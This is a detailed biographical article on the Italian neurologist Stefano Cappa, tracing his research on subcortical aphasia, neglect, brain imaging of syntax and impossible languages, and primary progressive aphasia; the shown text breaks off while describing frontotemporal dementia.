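# Stefano F. Cappa: neurologist, researcher on language and the brain, and co-author of a critique of large language models

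## Medical training and early research on aphasia, 1977–1999

Stefano Francesco Cappa is an Italian neurologist and cognitive neuroscientist. He is an emeritus professor at the University Institute for Advanced Studies (IUSS) in Pavia and sees patients as a consultant at the Istituto Auxologico in Milan, according to EAN Campus, the teaching site of the European Academy of Neurology. He has spent his career studying patients who lose language after a stroke or in dementia, and imaging the brain while people use language. In 2023 he drew on this work to argue, with the linguists Andrea Moro and Matteo Greco, that large language models (the neural networks behind chatbots) are unsuitable models of the human language faculty.

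### Training in Boston and Milan

According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Cappa's first stay abroad was in 1977, at the Behavioral Neurology Unit of the Veterans Administration Hospital in Boston, while he was still a medical student. He took his medical degree at the University of Milan in 1978 and qualified there as a specialist in neurology in 1982, both with honours. From 1982 to 1988 he was a staff neurologist at Niguarda Ca' Granda, a large public hospital in Milan.

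Cappa's first papers came from a Milanese group that was already studying language loss after strokes deep in the brain. Luigi Vignolo, his co-author on several of these papers, also supervised Costanza Papagno's 1981 Milan thesis on non-verbal intelligence in such patients, according to her *Curriculum dell'attività formativa e scientifico-didattica*. Papagno became another of Cappa's co-authors.

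### Aphasia and the lesion method

Aphasia is the loss or impairment of language caused by brain damage. People with aphasia may be unable to find words, put a sentence together or follow what someone else says, even if they hear well and move their lips and tongue normally. Aphasia affects about a third of stroke patients, according to *Remote cortical atrophy and language outcomes after chronic left subcortical stroke*, and in most people it follows damage to the left hemisphere.

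In textbook accounts, aphasia results from damage to the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and above all to two regions. Broca's area lies in the lower part of the left frontal lobe. It is named after the French surgeon Paul Broca, who in 1861 described a man with almost no speech and damage in that part of the brain. Neurologists have long linked it to speech and grammar. Its rear portion is called Brodmann area 44, under a system that numbers areas of the cortex by the arrangement of their cells. Wernicke's area lies further back, in the temporal lobe, and is traditionally linked to comprehension.

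Broca's reasoning is the model for what neurologists call the lesion method. The researcher gives the same language tests to patients with damage in a known place and patients whose damage lies elsewhere, then infers what the region does from what the first group has lost. The method's great strength is that it provides evidence about whether a function needs a region, whereas activity in a healthy brain shows only that the region is active during the task. One weakness is that a stroke damages whatever tissue the affected artery supplies, so a lesion seldom matches a functional boundary. Another is that damage in one place can stop an intact region from working, and much of Cappa's early research concerns this problem.

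Until the 1970s, neurologists usually had to wait for an autopsy to learn where a patient's brain was damaged. Computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections of the head from X-rays taken at many angles, let them see a haemorrhage or an area of dead tissue in a living patient. CT shows only structure, so tissue that looks normal on the scan may be getting too little blood or doing very little. Positron emission tomography (PET) can detect some of these problems. The patient receives a radioactive tracer, and the scanner maps where it collects, which indicates blood flow or glucose use depending on the tracer. Single photon emission computed tomography (SPECT) is a similar but simpler technique that produces less sharp images.

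### Can damage below the cortex cause aphasia?

The thalamus and the basal ganglia lie beneath the cortex, with bundles of nerve fibres running between and around them. The thalamus is a mass of grey matter that exchanges signals with nearly all of the cortex, and the basal ganglia are a group of structures best known for their part in movement. For most of the twentieth century, neurologists doubted that damage to this deep region could cause aphasia, and two of the leading European textbooks of the 1960s did not mention aphasia from thalamic lesions. Doctors reconsidered the question when CT scans of some aphasic patients showed a deep haemorrhage and an apparently normal cortex.

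Cappa and Vignolo published one of the first such reports in *Cortex* in 1979, a year after Cappa's degree. They described the aphasia that follows a left thalamic haemorrhage as having "transcortical" features. The term comes from a nineteenth-century classification and describes aphasias in which patients can still repeat what they hear, even though their own speech or comprehension is impaired. Spared repetition suggests that the route from hearing a word to saying it still works. On the classical view, that route runs through the cortical language areas, so the pattern fitted a patient whose cortex was intact. In 1983 Cappa and Vignolo, with Cavallotti, Guidotti and Papagno, extended the comparison of CT scans with language disorders to subcortical aphasia more generally.

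*Aphasia does not always follow left thalamic hemorrhage* (1986), by Cappa, Papagno, Vignolo and Giuseppe Vallar, described five right-handed patients with a recent haemorrhage in the back part of the left thalamus, confirmed by CT. A standard language examination within a month of the stroke found no aphasia in any of them. This complicated the obvious interpretation of aphasia after damage to the thalamus or basal ganglia, which is that these structures themselves contribute to language. The five cases gave some support to the idea that only some parts of the thalamus matter for language, but in the published literature the site of the lesion did not always predict whether an individual patient would be aphasic. Cappa and his colleagues suggested that the aphasia might instead result from reduced blood flow and metabolism in cortex that looks undamaged on CT.

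If the cortex has become less active, the aphasia may be cortical even though the lesion that caused it is deeper in the brain. This rival explanation changes what researchers can learn about language from a deep lesion.

In *Aphasia and neglect after subcortical stroke* (1987), Perani, Vallar and colleagues, with Cappa as third author, studied sixteen patients whose strokes were confined to the deep structures of one hemisphere, as confirmed by CT. They examined each patient for aphasia and for spatial neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space that is typical of right-hemisphere damage, and measured blood flow in the cortex with SPECT. Cortical blood flow was reduced significantly more in patients with aphasia after left-sided strokes, and in patients with neglect after right-sided ones, than in patients with neither disorder. Every patient had a deep lesion, so a deep lesion alone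 could not explain why only some had aphasia or neglect. Perani and colleagues concluded that the disturbance of the cortex was the crucial factor. They attributed it to diaschisis, the loss of function in an intact region when damage elsewhere cuts off its usual connections.

Larger deep lesions had larger effects on the cortex, so lesion size could in principle contribute to both the low blood flow and the symptoms. A follow-up study made the link between blood flow and symptoms more convincing. In *Recovery from aphasia and neglect after subcortical stroke*, Vallar, Perani and colleagues (1988), including Cappa, scanned six aphasic patients and two with neglect soon after the stroke and again between one and six months later. All eight recovered almost completely without treatment, and their cortical blood flow improved significantly. Worse aphasia was associated with lower cortical blood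 flow at both examinations. The study could not show that the return of blood flow caused the return of language, because it had no group of patients who failed to recover.

The low blood flow in the cortex could have been due to diaschisis or to a narrowed or blocked artery, which may kill the deep tissue and leave the cortex above it alive but short of blood. The distinction affects treatment, because a doctor may be able to reopen an artery. Later work largely favoured the arterial explanation for deep strokes outside the thalamus. *Aphasia or Neglect after Thalamic Stroke* (Sebastian, Schein and colleagues, 2014) summarises earlier evidence that a shortage of blood in the cortex accounts for most aphasia and neglect after acute strokes of this kind, and that the symptoms reverse when flow returns. This evidence supports the Milan group's main claim, that the trouble lies in the cortex,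 more than its proposed mechanism, diaschisis.

Demeurisse (1990) measured blood flow in 43 right-handed people with deep left-hemisphere strokes, 29 of them aphasic, and found that the effect on the cortex could explain whether a patient had aphasia and how severe it was, but not which type. In *Subcortical Aphasia*, Nadeau and Crosson (1997) reviewed the published cases and counted 17 strokes in the basal ganglia and neighbouring fibres of the language-dominant hemisphere that had caused no aphasia. Other strokes there had, between them, caused nearly every conceivable pattern of language impairment. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the basal ganglia perform one definite step in producing or understanding a sentence, because damage to a part with a fixed function would be expected to cause a recognisable impairment.

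Researchers still disagree about how damage to the thalamus, which Cappa studied at the start of his career, causes aphasia. One proposal is that the thalamus normally compares the meaning a speaker intends with the words the cortex supplies, and sends back an error signal until they match. Another is diaschisis, which would fit the often short duration of thalamic aphasia, as the 2022 review *Thalamic Aphasia* points out. However, *Remote cortical atrophy* cites a study in which most patients with a left thalamic infarct and aphasia had no shortage of blood in the cortex. This is stronger evidence against poor blood supply to the cortex as the cause than against diaschisis, since a region can lose its input without losing its blood supply. Researchers also disagree about the symptoms. *The contribution of white matter pathology, hypoperfusion, lesion load, and stroke recurrence* compares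 two series of patients with left thalamic damage. In one, 69% had moderate to severe trouble naming things, while in the other only 19% had any naming deficit.

Vallar, Cappa and Claus Wallesch edited a book on neuropsychological disorders after subcortical damage in 1992, which Vallar (2017) lists among his publications.

### Cold water and spatial neglect

Left neglect, the other disorder in the 1987 SPECT study, gave Cappa a more dramatic example of a reversible deficit. People with left neglect bump into things on their left, fail to notice people standing there, and may wash only the right side of the body, even though their eyes may be healthy. In a well-known experiment, Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti asked patients to imagine standing in Milan's Piazza del Duomo with their backs to the cathedral. As *Vestibular and Multi-Sensory Influences Upon Self-Motion Perception* recounts,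 the patients left out the places on the left of the imagined scene, then named those places when asked to picture the square from the opposite side. They still knew the places but could not recall them from the first position.

Doctors had known since 1941 that cold water in the left ear could briefly relieve neglect. The procedure, called caloric vestibular stimulation, is routinely used to test the balance organs. Cold water cools the ear canal and makes fluid in the semicircular canals circulate. The patient feels dizzy, and the eyes drift slowly towards the stimulated side. Rubens (1985), in *Caloric stimulation and unilateral visual neglect*, tried the procedure on 18 stroke patients with left visual neglect. All but one improved with cold water in the left ear or warm water in the right. The patient who did not improve also had no eye-movement response to the water. Rubens thought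 the benefit came largely from eye movements, because the water made it easier for patients to look left and find what they had been missing.

Cappa, Sterzi, Vallar and Bisiach reported in *Neuropsychologia* in 1987 that stimulation also relieved two problems for which this account does not work well. These were personal neglect, in which patients ignore the left side of their own body, and anosognosia, in which patients are unaware of their illness and may deny that a paralysed arm is paralysed. Neither depends on looking to the left. A person can reach for his left hand with his eyes shut, and moving his eyes will not by itself make him aware that his arm is weak. *Caloric vestibular stimulation* (Bottini, Gandola and colleagues, 2013) cites the 1987 paper among the clinical reports that undermined the eye-movement explanation.

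Caloric vestibular stimulation relieves neglect for only 10 to 15 minutes, according to Miller and Ngo (2007) in *Studies of caloric vestibular stimulation*. That is too brief to make it a good treatment as it stands, but the effect is still informative. If a patient can notice his left side even for that long, the stroke cannot have destroyed everything he needs to notice it.

Vallar, Cappa and three colleagues extended the idea to touch. In *Temporary Remission of Left Hemianesthesia after Vestibular Stimulation* (1990), they described three patients with right-hemisphere damage and neglect who had lost feeling on the left side of the body. Stimulation temporarily restored the feeling. The patients seemed to be receiving the signals without becoming conscious of them, although a neurologist would normally take such numbness for a basic sensory loss. Vallar and his colleagues attributed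 this to attention. Bottini and colleagues, who include one of the 1990 authors, now doubt that attention is the main factor, because cold water in the left ear also restored feeling on the *right* side in patients with left-hemisphere damage, whom a leftward shift of attention should not have helped. They favour a direct effect of balance signals on the brain areas that handle touch. Cappa also took part in a 1994 PET study that traced where balance signals arrive in the human brain.

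### Brescia and the study of recovery

By then he had left Niguarda. Cappa lists two research stays around the time of the move. The first, in 1987, was at the Department of Brain and Cognitive Science of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Memory Clinic at Massachusetts General Hospital. The second, in 1988, was in the PET section of the Medical Research Council's Cyclotron Unit at Hammersmith Hospital in London. A cyclotron is a particle accelerator that makes the short-lived tracers for PET. In 1988 he became assistant professor at the University of Brescia medical school and head of the neuropsychology laboratory in its neurological department. He became associate professor of neurology and neurological rehabilitation in 1992. From 1993 to 1995 he held a grant for research on recovery from aphasia under BIOMED, a European biomedical research programme.

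Many people with aphasia improve in the months after a stroke, although the dead tissue does not grow back. Some neurologists thought the undamaged right hemisphere helped. In *A PET follow-up study of recovery after stroke in acute aphasics* (1997), Cappa, Perani and colleagues looked directly for changes in the brain during recovery. They gave eight patients a standard language examination and a PET scan of glucose use within two weeks of a left-hemisphere stroke, and repeated both six months later.

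At the first scan, glucose use was low well beyond the lesion, in structurally intact regions of both hemispheres. This diaschisis was more extensive than in the SPECT studies, extending to the hemisphere opposite the lesion. Six months later, all eight patients had recovered substantially in some aspects of language, and all had higher glucose use in both hemispheres. Improvement in language correlated with the rise in glucose use in several cortical and subcortical regions of the right hemisphere.

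Cappa and colleagues concluded that recovery in the first months is associated with the lifting of diaschisis in intact tissue, especially in the right hemisphere. The results did not establish that the right hemisphere had taken over language. The scans measured how much glucose a region used, which cannot show whether it was processing language, and eight patients are few for correlations across many regions. Settling the question required scanning patients while they were understanding speech. *Dynamics of language reorganization after stroke* (2006) reports such a study. It followed 14 aphasic patients from the acute to the chronic stage, scanning them repeatedly during a listening task with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

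Cappa returned to MIT in 1997 and spent July 1998 at a Max Planck institute in Leipzig. In 1999 he left the University of Brescia for a chair of cognitive neuroscience at Vita-Salute San Raffaele University in Milan.

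## Brain imaging of language at San Raffaele and the experiments with Andrea Moro, 1999–2015

Cappa held the San Raffaele chair until 2013. He was also dean of psychology from November 2000 to November 2009, according to a short biography from JPND, a European programme for research on neurodegenerative disease. He lists himself as director of neurology at San Raffaele Turro, a hospital in Milan, from 2000 to 2013. He spent August at MIT in 1999, 2000 and 2001, and was a summer visitor at the cognitive science department of the University of California San Diego from 2002 to 2005.

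In these years Cappa published with Elizabeth Bates, a San Diego psychologist who argued that grammar is not inborn and that children acquire it through general learning abilities. Andrea Moro, the linguist with whom he studied syntax, held the opposite view.

Cappa ran his laboratory with Daniela Perani, the first author of the 1987 SPECT study of subcortical strokes. Perani had been a research fellow at the Hammersmith cyclotron unit in 1987–1988, around the time of Cappa's stay, and became full professor of neuroscience at San Raffaele in 2001, according to Vita-Salute San Raffaele University's *Perani Daniela*. Marco Tettamanti, a Swiss biologist whose master's thesis was on fruit fly brains, was a research fellow in their laboratory from 2000 to 2003, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He led several of the experiments described below.

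In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Cognitive Neurology*, a clinical textbook that Cappa edited with four colleagues. It is the only book mentioned by title in his speaker profile for Festival della Mente, an Italian festival of ideas.

Much of the laboratory's work on language used healthy volunteers. Researchers can choose the task a volunteer does in a scanner, whereas in a lesion study they cannot choose the damage. The usual imaging method is subtraction, which Zucchi (2022) explains using finger-tapping in *Lingua e cervello*, lecture slides from the University of Milan. The researcher measures blood flow while a person taps his fingers, measures it again in the same conditions without the tapping, and subtracts the second measurement from the first at every point in the brain. This cancels out the effects of anything the person was doing both times, such as hearing noises or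 looking at something. The more closely the two conditions match, the more reliable the result, but a close match is hard to achieve in language research.

### Nouns, verbs and actions

Some people with aphasia have more trouble with verbs than with nouns, and others have the reverse. Trouble with verbs tends to follow damage to the left frontal and parietal lobes, and trouble with nouns tends to follow damage to the left temporal lobe. In *The neural correlates of verb and noun processing*, Perani, Cappa and colleagues (1999) looked for the same division in healthy people, using PET scans taken while volunteers read nouns, verbs and invented words and decided whether each was a real word. Parts of the left frontal and temporal cortex responded only to verbs, and no region responded more to nouns than to verbs. The scans therefore reproduced at most half of the expected pattern, and one of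 the verb regions was in the temporal lobe, where damage tends to cause trouble with nouns.

In the 2011 review *Nouns and verbs in the brain*, Vigliocco, Vinson, Druks, Barber and Cappa explained that such results were hard to reconcile because most experiments had not separated grammar from meaning. The nouns usually named objects and the verbs usually named actions, so a difference between them could come from either source. When the reviewers separated the two, they found a clear difference in the brain between words for objects and words for actions. Differences due to grammatical class alone appeared mainly when the task or the language made heavier demands on grammar. The reviewers concluded that the brain does not sort its vocabulary into nouns and verbs as such.

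The laboratory studied words for actions in more detail. In *Listening to action-related sentences activates fronto-parietal motor circuits* (2005), Tettamanti, Buccino and colleagues, including Cappa and Perani, used fMRI to scan people while they listened to sentences about actions of the mouth, hand or leg, and to abstract sentences with a similar structure. The action sentences produced more activity than the abstract ones in a left-hemisphere network that included Broca's area and the parts of the premotor cortex that help plan movements of the relevant body part. Some researchers take such results to mean that people understand an action word partly by simulating the action. The scans are also compatible with listeners understanding the sentence first and the motor activity following. Testing whether the motor areas are necessary for understanding would require studying patients with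 damage there or temporarily disrupting those areas.

A 2008 study by Tettamanti, Cappa, Moro and others found that sentences denying an action produced less activity in this network than sentences affirming it.

Cappa also co-wrote two studies of bilingual people. *The acquisition of natural language syntax* (Tettamanti and Weniger, 2003) summarises both. The 1998 study found comparable brain activity for both languages in people highly proficient in their second language. The 2003 study found that Italian-German bilinguals who had learned German after the age of six showed different activity when judging German grammar than when judging Italian grammar, even if they spoke German very well.

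### The 2001 experiment: errors in meaningless sentences

Andrea Moro is an Italian linguist who works in the tradition of the American linguist Noam Chomsky and has taught at San Raffaele and at IUSS in Pavia. Moro (2024) says his main contributions include a theory of symmetry-breaking in syntax and research on how the brain responds to "possible" and "impossible" languages.

Syntax is the set of rules by which words combine into phrases and sentences. Chomsky has argued since 1957 that these rules are autonomous, in that they do not reduce to rules about meaning or anything else. Zucchi illustrates the point with two bad Italian sentences. *Il gatto è dispari* means "The cat is an odd number", which is nonsense. *Gatto il è dispari* is the same nonsense with "the" after "cat". Any Italian speaker notices that something else is wrong with the second sentence, and this cannot be a problem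 of meaning, since neither sentence makes sense.

If syntax is autonomous, it might also have its own network in the brain. Such a network is hard to isolate because a person reading an ordinary sentence recognises the letters and sounds, checks the word order and the agreement between subject and verb, and works out the meaning all at the same time. A scan shows the combined activity. In *Syntax and the brain* (2001), Moro, Tettamanti, Perani, Cappa and colleagues used two techniques to separate these processes.

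The first was to replace the content words with pseudowords, which look like words of the language but mean nothing. An Italian reader of *Molte grapotte amionarono* knows that *molte* means "many" and can tell from the endings that *grapotte* is a plural noun and *amionarono* a past-tense verb. But the reader has no meaning to retrieve from memory for either pseudoword. The sentence keeps its grammar, and the only meaning left is the little carried by the small words and endings.

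The second device was to plant errors of different kinds. The examples below are from Zucchi.

| Kind of error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Phonological | *Il sinciatnraco accutrina* | Italian does not allow the consonants *tnr* together |
| Morphosyntactic | *I giappenti ha taggalato le tospe* | A plural subject has a singular verb |
| Syntactic | *Grapotte molte amionarono* | "Many" comes after its noun |

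In one condition, the volunteers read correct pseudoword sentences and pressed a button at the end of each. In the others, they read a mix of correct and faulty sentences and pressed the button when they finished the sentence or found the error. PET measured blood flow throughout. Subtracting the values for correct sentences from those for one kind of error left the activity associated with detecting that error.

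Both syntactic and morphosyntactic errors activated a deep part of Broca's area and a region in the right inferior frontal lobe. The left caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia, and the left insula, an area of cortex folded inside the brain, responded only to syntactic errors. Moro and colleagues inferred that these two structures take part in computing syntax.

Zucchi treats the result as neurological evidence that syntax is autonomous. The result supports part of that claim well, because the network responded to sentences with almost no meaning, so its activity cannot depend on working out what a sentence says. The evidence for a network that handles only word order is weaker, because Broca's area also responded to agreement errors, which leaves the caudate and the insula as support. Finding errors is also an unusual way to use grammar. If a misplaced article is more noticeable than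 a wrong verb ending, or harder to make sense of, that could explain some of the extra activity.

Cappa's earlier work on deep strokes had traced the aphasia to the cortex, but the PET experiment suggested that the caudate, a deep structure, has a part in grammar. Both findings can be true, because a region may contribute to a task without being indispensable to it. Nadeau and Crosson counted some strokes in and around the basal ganglia as causing no aphasia, which supports this explanation, although a standard bedside test could miss a mild difficulty with syntax.

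### Impossible languages and rigid rules

An impossible language is an invented language with rules that occur in no known human language, though the rules may be simple and logical. Moro wanted to know whether the brain treats such rules differently from those of real languages. He and Cappa returned to the idea in their 2023 article on large language models.

In Italian, for example, the negation *non* goes directly before the verb. It is the second word in *Paolo non mangia la pera* ("Paolo does not eat the pear") and the fifth in *Il fratello di Paolo non mangia la pera* ("Paolo's brother does not eat the pear"). An impossible rule would put the negation after the third word of every sentence. The University of Verona's *Linguistica generale* (2013), a handout based on a book by Moro, gives *Paolo mangia la no pera*, in which the negation separates "the" from "pear". Applied to the longer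 sentence, the rule produces *Il fratello di no Paolo mangia la pera*, with the negation in the middle of the subject. A person can follow this rule by counting to three, without knowing which word is the verb or where the subject ends.

German fits this pattern even though the verb comes second in a main clause, because it comes after the first phrase, however many words that phrase contains. *Hat* is the second word in *Gestern hat Johann ein Buch gelesen* ("Yesterday Johann read a book") but the third in *In Berlin hat Johann ein Buch gelesen* ("In Berlin Johann read a book"). A speaker therefore has to recognise phrases to apply the rule.

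Tettamanti, Rotondi and colleagues (2009), in *Syntax without language*, call a rule "rigid" if it places a word at a fixed distance from another, whatever the structure of the sentence. The negation rule is rigid because it fixes the distance from the first word. Rules in human languages are non-rigid because the distance can always grow. An English speaker can expand "a horrible flu" to "a horrible nasty bad flu", and "horrible" still describes the flu. Likewise, "if" leads the listener to expect "then", but any number of words can come between them. Idioms such as "kick the bucket" do have fixed distances, but Tettamanti and colleagues set them aside on the ground that they behave like compound words; "The bucket was kicked by John", for example, no longer means that John died.

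### Learning rules in the scanner

Tettamanti, Moro, Perani and three colleagues published an experiment with such rules in 2002. Cappa was not an author, but his 2009 study builds on it. Tettamanti and Weniger describe the procedure. Fourteen Italian speakers read pseudoword sentences during fMRI and had to work out a new rule from them, without an explanation. They then judged whether further sentences obeyed it. There were four rules:

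- the article comes immediately after its noun (possible);
- the auxiliary verb comes immediately after the main verb (possible);
- the article comes immediately after the second word of the sentence (impossible);
- the auxiliary verb comes immediately after the third word of the sentence (impossible).

The possible rules are wrong for Italian but of a kind that human languages use. They do not perfectly fit the later definition of "non-rigid", since an article directly after its noun is also at a fixed distance from it. They differ from the impossible rules mainly in that they depend on which noun or verb a word belongs with, rather than on a count from the start of the sentence.

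The volunteers learned both kinds of rule. Reaction times and accuracy did not differ significantly between them, and by the last block the volunteers were about as accurate with the new rules as with Italian grammar. "Impossible" rules are therefore ones not found in the world's languages, but people can still learn them. The similar performance also makes it less likely that the scans differed because one kind of rule was harder.

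Both kinds of rule activated a network in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain. Only the possible rules activated Brodmann area 44, in Broca's area, more than ordinary Italian sentences did. Activity there also rose more as volunteers learned possible rules than as they learned impossible ones, and it was higher in volunteers who used the possible rules more accurately. The impossible rules activated other regions, mostly in the right hemisphere.

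The statistics are a reason for some caution about the results. Tettamanti and Weniger report that the main comparisons used a fixed-effects analysis, which supports conclusions about the fourteen people scanned but not about people in general. The analysis of change over time allowed broader conclusions, but it used a lenient threshold that did not correct for the large number of brain locations tested.

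A second, better-known experiment was reported in *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct* (2003), by Mariacristina Musso, Moro and five others, not including Cappa. German speakers learned real rules of Italian or Japanese and "unreal" rules that used the same vocabulary. One unreal rule put the negation in fourth place, and another formed questions by reversing the order of all the words. According to Zucchi, the learners received an explanation of each rule, unlike the volunteers in 2002. In both languages, activity in Broca's area increased over time only with the real rules. In a commentary on the study, *Does Broca's play by the rules?* (2003), Marcus, Vouloumanos and Sag asked whether Broca's area could be a neural basis for universal grammar, the set of principles that in Chomsky's theory all human languages share.

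### The 2009 experiment: the same rules without words

Neither study had tested whether the response in Broca's area was confined to language. Tettamanti and Weniger had suggested in 2003 that it might not be, and that the same network could respond to any task with a hierarchical structure. Cappa, Moro and their co-authors examined this possibility in *Syntax without language*.

Tettamanti and colleagues scanned sixteen healthy Italian speakers with fMRI while they learned rules about rows of symbols. Certain symbols in a row had to match, as a subject and verb agree, and the matching depended on their colour and size. The matching symbols were always in fixed positions under the rigid rules, but their positions varied from row to row under the non-rigid rules. The volunteers first saw a block of correct rows, from which they could work out the rule. They then saw correct and incorrect rows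 in random order and judged each by pressing a button, after which a message told them whether they were right.

Area 44 responded when volunteers learned non-rigid rules but not when they learned rigid ones, and the response varied with how much they improved. Tettamanti and colleagues then formally compared the scans with those from the 2002 language experiment and found the same pattern in both. They concluded that a single "grammar without words" serves several higher mental functions.

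This result strengthens one part of Moro's argument and weakens another. It reproduces the distinction between the two kinds of rule with new volunteers and very different material, so the 2002 finding is less likely to be an artefact of using pseudoword sentences. But if area 44 responds in the same way to coloured symbols, its response to possible grammars is not evidence that it deals only with language. It may instead handle a kind of structure that language shares with other activities. A defender of a language-specific faculty could reply that the volunteers described the symbols to themselves in words, or that the language faculty also has other uses. Testing the first reply would require an experiment that prevents silent speech, and accepting the second would mean giving up much of what "language-specific" usually means.

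Working memory is another possible explanation. Tettamanti and Weniger note that area 44 is also associated with keeping words in mind for a few seconds. A person looking for a match in an unpredictable position has to remember the first symbol while searching, whereas someone who knows the position can look straight at it. This could explain much of the 2009 result. It explains the 2002 experiment less well, because the possible rules in that experiment put the article right next to its noun and left little to remember.

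The experiments also leave open why the brain makes the distinction. Moro has asked whether the limits on human languages are cultural, conventional, accidental or neurobiological, and in *Impossible Languages and the Architecture of Human Grammars* he describes the imaging results as strong evidence that they are neurobiological. The results show that adult brains respond differently to the two kinds of rule, but every volunteer had spoken Italian or German for about twenty years or more, and both languages use only possible rules. Long practice could produce the same difference in Broca's area as an inborn constraint. Musso, Moro and their colleagues allowed for both influences, writing that biological constraints and language experience interact in that area.

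The idea that Broca's area was the "seat of syntax" was popular for many years, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which now attributes syntactic processing to a connected network of frontal and temporal areas, mainly on the left. The San Raffaele results are fairly consistent with this view. The 2001 experiment found several active regions, and in the 2002 study, possible rules activated parts of the left temporal lobe more than impossible ones did.

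### Syntactic errors in schizophrenia

Cappa and Moro later returned to patients with the method of planted errors. People with schizophrenia often speak in a way that is hard to follow, and psychiatrists have usually attributed this to a problem with meaning. In *Detecting syntactic and semantic anomalies in schizophrenia* (2015), Moro, Bambini, Cappa and colleagues tested that view by asking 58 patients and 30 healthy people to find errors in short and long sentences. Some sentences broke syntactic principles that Chomskyan linguists consider universal. Others were grammatical but contradicted themselves, so a reader could find the error only by working out the meaning of the whole sentence.

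The patients were worse than the healthy group at finding the syntactic errors, in both short and long sentences, but not significantly worse at finding the contradictions. Neither working memory nor the severity of their psychiatric symptoms explained the difference. This pattern is the opposite of what the traditional account predicts, and it suggests that syntax can be impaired in an illness without an obvious lesion. The study does not rule out problems with other aspects of meaning, such as word choice, and it included no brain scans to connect the patients' errors with Broca's area.

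## Dementia research and the move to Pavia, 2000–2026

Cappa's work on dementia began in the 1990s. He lists a consultancy at the Lombardy region's Alzheimer's research centre from 1993 to 1997. From 1997 to 2000 he also ran the neuropsychology laboratory at San Giovanni di Dio, a research hospital in Brescia. According to Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024), his three most cited papers are all on diagnosing degenerative brain disease. Each has between about 2,700 and 3,900 citations, compared with 925 for the fourth, the 2005 study of action sentences. Large international groups wrote the top three, with Cappa as one of many authors.

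### When language fails without a stroke

Primary progressive aphasia is a group of degenerative diseases in which language slowly declines before other abilities and remains the worst affected. Brain scans show no stroke or tumour to explain the decline. At first, patients manage their daily lives except for activities that need language, such as using the telephone. Doctors described such patients in the 1890s, but modern research began with six cases that the neurologist Marsel Mesulam published in 1982, according to *Longitudinal Changes in Cognition, Behaviours, and Functional Abilities*.

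In dementia patients, an aphasia specialist can study damage to brain areas that strokes usually spare, because degeneration does not follow the territory of an artery. But the damage has no sharp edge and keeps spreading, so a finding may hold only for one stage of the illness.

Gorno-Tempini, Hillis and colleagues (2011), in *Classification of primary progressive aphasia and its variants*, divided the condition into three variants.

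People with the **semantic variant** lose the meanings of words. They cannot name things, and they stop understanding less common words such as "zebra" while still understanding "cat". Later they may fail to recognise an object even when they see, touch or smell it. They can still pronounce words normally, repeat what they hear and speak in mostly grammatical sentences. The damage is at the front of the temporal lobes, usually worse on the left.

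In the **nonfluent variant**, speech becomes slow and laboured. Patients distort the sounds of words, leave out small words and grammatical endings, or both. They may misunderstand a sentence with difficult syntax, such as "The car that the truck hit was green", but they understand single words and know what objects are for. The damage is in the insula and the left frontal lobe, including the region around Broca's area.

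People with the **logopenic variant** (from the Greek for "lack of words") keep stopping to search for a word. They articulate well and make no obvious grammatical errors. They understand single words and can often repeat them, but they cannot repeat a sentence. The damage is where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet.

In the semantic variant, patients' speech loses much of its word meaning but its grammar stays mostly intact, roughly as in the written sentences with pseudowords from the 2001 experiment. The separation is imperfect, because these patients sometimes choose a wrong ending or function word, but it supports the view that grammar and word meaning depend on partly different brain systems.

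### Defining the logopenic variant

Cappa took part in a study of the logopenic variant when researchers still disputed whether it existed. *The logopenic/phonological variant of primary progressive aphasia* (Gorno-Tempini, Brambati and colleagues, 2008) described six new patients, four in San Francisco and two at San Raffaele Turro in Milan. The researchers suspected a fault in the phonological loop, the part of short-term memory that holds the sounds of words for a few seconds and refreshes them by silent repetition.

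The patients could repeat one or two digits but did very badly with more than three. Pointing to the digits instead of saying them did not help, so the difficulty was not in speaking. Healthy people remember letters that sound different slightly better than letters that sound alike, such as B, C and D. The patients did not, which suggests that the store of sounds itself was damaged. One patient, asked to repeat "It looks as if nobody is around", kept the meaning but not the wording, saying "It looks like nobody is there".

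A weak short-term memory for sounds would also explain why the patients misunderstood sentences. If they had lost the rules of syntax, they would have had more trouble with grammatically complex sentences, but complexity made no clear difference. A person whose grammar is largely intact can therefore fail a comprehension test because he forgets the beginning of a sentence before reaching the end.

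Six patients is a small sample, and Gorno-Tempini and colleagues chose people who could sit through many testing sessions. The brain scans make the result more convincing because all six patients had shrinkage or low blood flow at the back of the left temporal lobe, even though the San Francisco group used magnetic resonance imaging and the Milan group used SPECT.

The 2011 classification, which Cappa wrote with nineteen co-authors, included the logopenic variant. The group met three times between 2006 and 2009. The clinicians watched videos of 12 patients, and each marked which of 17 features of speech and language were present. They agreed more than 80% of the time on 15 of the features, and 13 went into the classification. This is good evidence that experts recognise the same symptoms, but not that the variants are separate diseases. Gorno-Tempini and colleagues themselves wrote that a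 variant indicates only the probable underlying disease.

That probability turned out to be high for the logopenic variant. In *Rates of Amyloid Imaging Positivity in Patients With Primary Progressive Aphasia*, Santos-Santos, Rabinovici and colleagues used PET to look for amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. They found it in 25 of 26 logopenic patients, but only 4 of 28 with the semantic variant and 3 of 31 with the nonfluent variant. A doctor can therefore learn a good deal from a careful language examination about which disease a patient is likely to have.

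The three variants are not clearly separated, and some patients fit none of them. *Heterogeneity and overlap in the continuum of linguistic profile* (2024) reports that logopenic patients differ considerably from one another and that several researchers want new criteria. Patients' symptoms also change over time. In *Degenerative Jargon Aphasia* (2013), Caffarra, Gardini and colleagues, including Cappa, followed one person over ten years from trouble finding words to unintelligible jargon.

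### Criteria for frontotemporal dementia

The semantic and nonfluent variants usually result from frontotemporal lobar degeneration, a family of diseases that damage the frontal and temporal lobes. The same diseases can change behaviour first. A person may become rude or impulsive, lose interest in others, repeat small rituals or binge on food. Doctors sometimes mistake this behavioural variant for a psychiatric illness or Alzheimer's disease.

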